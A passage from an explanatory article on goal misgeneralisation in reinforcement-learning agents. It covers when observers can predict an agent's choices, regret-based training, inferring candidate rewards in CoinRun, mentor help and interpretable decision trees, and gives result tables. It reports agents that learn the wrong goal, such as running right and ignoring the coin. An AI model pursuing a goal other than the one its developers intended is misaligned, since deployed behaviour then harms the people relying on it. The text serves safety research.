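- Three types have poor blood pressure. A cures one of them and B also cures one.

So A cures 40% of all patients and B cures 60%, and the AI prefers B. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The training data still show how the first two types respond to A and B, but nobody has seen how the other three respond when they have good blood pressure. A might cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B from 40% to 100%. In one world model that fits all the data, B cures 80% and A cures 20%, while in another, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so she can't predict which treatment it will choose.

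Behaviour is more informative when the new condition was common in training. If 90% of patients naturally had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, B would cure at least 90% of all patients and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision in this way. According to Friedl and colleagues, the bounds also extend to agents with a different objective, but only if that objective remains statistically correlated with the intended one in the new conditions.

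Testing can still be useful despite both results. Giving a few patients the second drug would provide new data, and examining the AI's internal model might show what the AI predicts will happen.

### Training on the cases that separate the goals

Including training situations in which the goals conflict can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in 2% of their training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a method that can find such situations automatically. While the agent trains, a second program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there.

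Suppose a mouse should go to the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. But the second program would find the other 1% of mazes, where the mouse's regret is 1, and train the mouse there until it learned to go to the cheese.

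The paper proves that if the agent's worst-case regret is at most ε, its expected reward after deployment is within ε of the best possible. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward instead wouldn't give this guarantee, because the program might pick mazes in which no mouse could reach the cheese. The guarantee assumes that the available levels include the situations the agent will meet after deployment and that the reward is correct in all of them. In the paper's grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always prevent it.

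Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the agent without any reward information from the new levels. They first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. From these and the original training data, an algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One new agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person looked at an image typical of each reward function and chose the right one, and the agent then trained on that. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

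| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than random movement to the right, which supports the view that it mostly got the coin by accident. Maximising the average of the two rewards raised the rate by about 6 percentage points without any human input, and the single human choice added about 6 more. Even then, the agent missed the coin in over a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it arrived at the two rewards, and the method can't help if neither of them is right. A language model could make the choice instead of a person, or review the agent's behaviour and suggest situations to test, but the agent might then learn the language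 model's mistakes.

### Asking for help, and reading the rules

An agent could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The researchers first let the original agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. It always performed better with this help than without it. But it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it reached the coin in the middle of a level.

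Asking the mentor for help at random times worked better than asking when the agent was unsure, probably because the mentor took over earlier with random asking. A detector for unusual images did no better than asking at random. Two other systems learned when to ask by training on the test levels. The one that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the original agent's internal activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often was.

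The researchers suggest that the original agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. But they took these activations from near the end of the network, so earlier layers may still have contained some information about it. Either way, an agent that ignores the feature that has changed will have trouble noticing that it needs help. A mentor also overrides the wrong goal only while it is in control, without correcting the agent's policy.

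A wrong goal would be easier to find and correct if engineers could read the policy directly. A decision tree makes each choice through a series of simple checks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a bank's tree that first checks whether an applicant already has a loan, then whether their balance is above a threshold, and then how old they are. Anyone can follow the checks and see which result leads to a refusal. If the hospital robot's policy were a tree, an engineer might find that it checks whether the corridor is dark just before the instruction to recharge, and see that it should check the time instead.

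Marton trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, which avoids the information loss that comes from converting a trained network into a tree. The thesis includes a case study on using these trees to detect goal misgeneralisation. But Marton notes that tree-based models don't handle images and text well, which makes them a poor fit for many of the agents that people most need to understand. A tree with thousands of questions would also be hard to read.

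The methods differ in which faults they can repair or reveal:

| Method | Wrong stored target | Wrong controlled variable | Wrong switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the search's target | Repairs it, if the agent also proposes suitable plans | No help without a target to replace | Helps only if the new target is active in every context |
| Disturbance test | Shows what the agent pursues, but not where the target is | Reveals it, if the engineer thinks of the right quantity | Reveals it, if she tests on both sides of the switch |
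| High-regret training | Can repair it | Can repair it | Can repair it, if the levels trigger the switch |
| Several reward hypotheses | Can repair it, if one hypothesis is right | Can repair it, if one hypothesis is right | Needs examples from both sides of the switch |
| Asking a mentor | Overrides it, if the agent asks in time | Overrides it, if the agent asks in time | Overrides it, if the agent asks in time |
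| Readable tree | May reveal it as a fixed value | May reveal it as the feature in a question | Reveals it most directly |

Retraining can repair a fault that nobody has located, but it may also hide one. An agent retrained on levels where the coin has been moved might now have the coin as its target, or it might keep its old habit of running right and add a rule to turn towards any coin it sees. Either kind of agent would do well on the new levels. To tell them apart, an engineer could hide the coin partway through a run and see whether the agent still goes to it.
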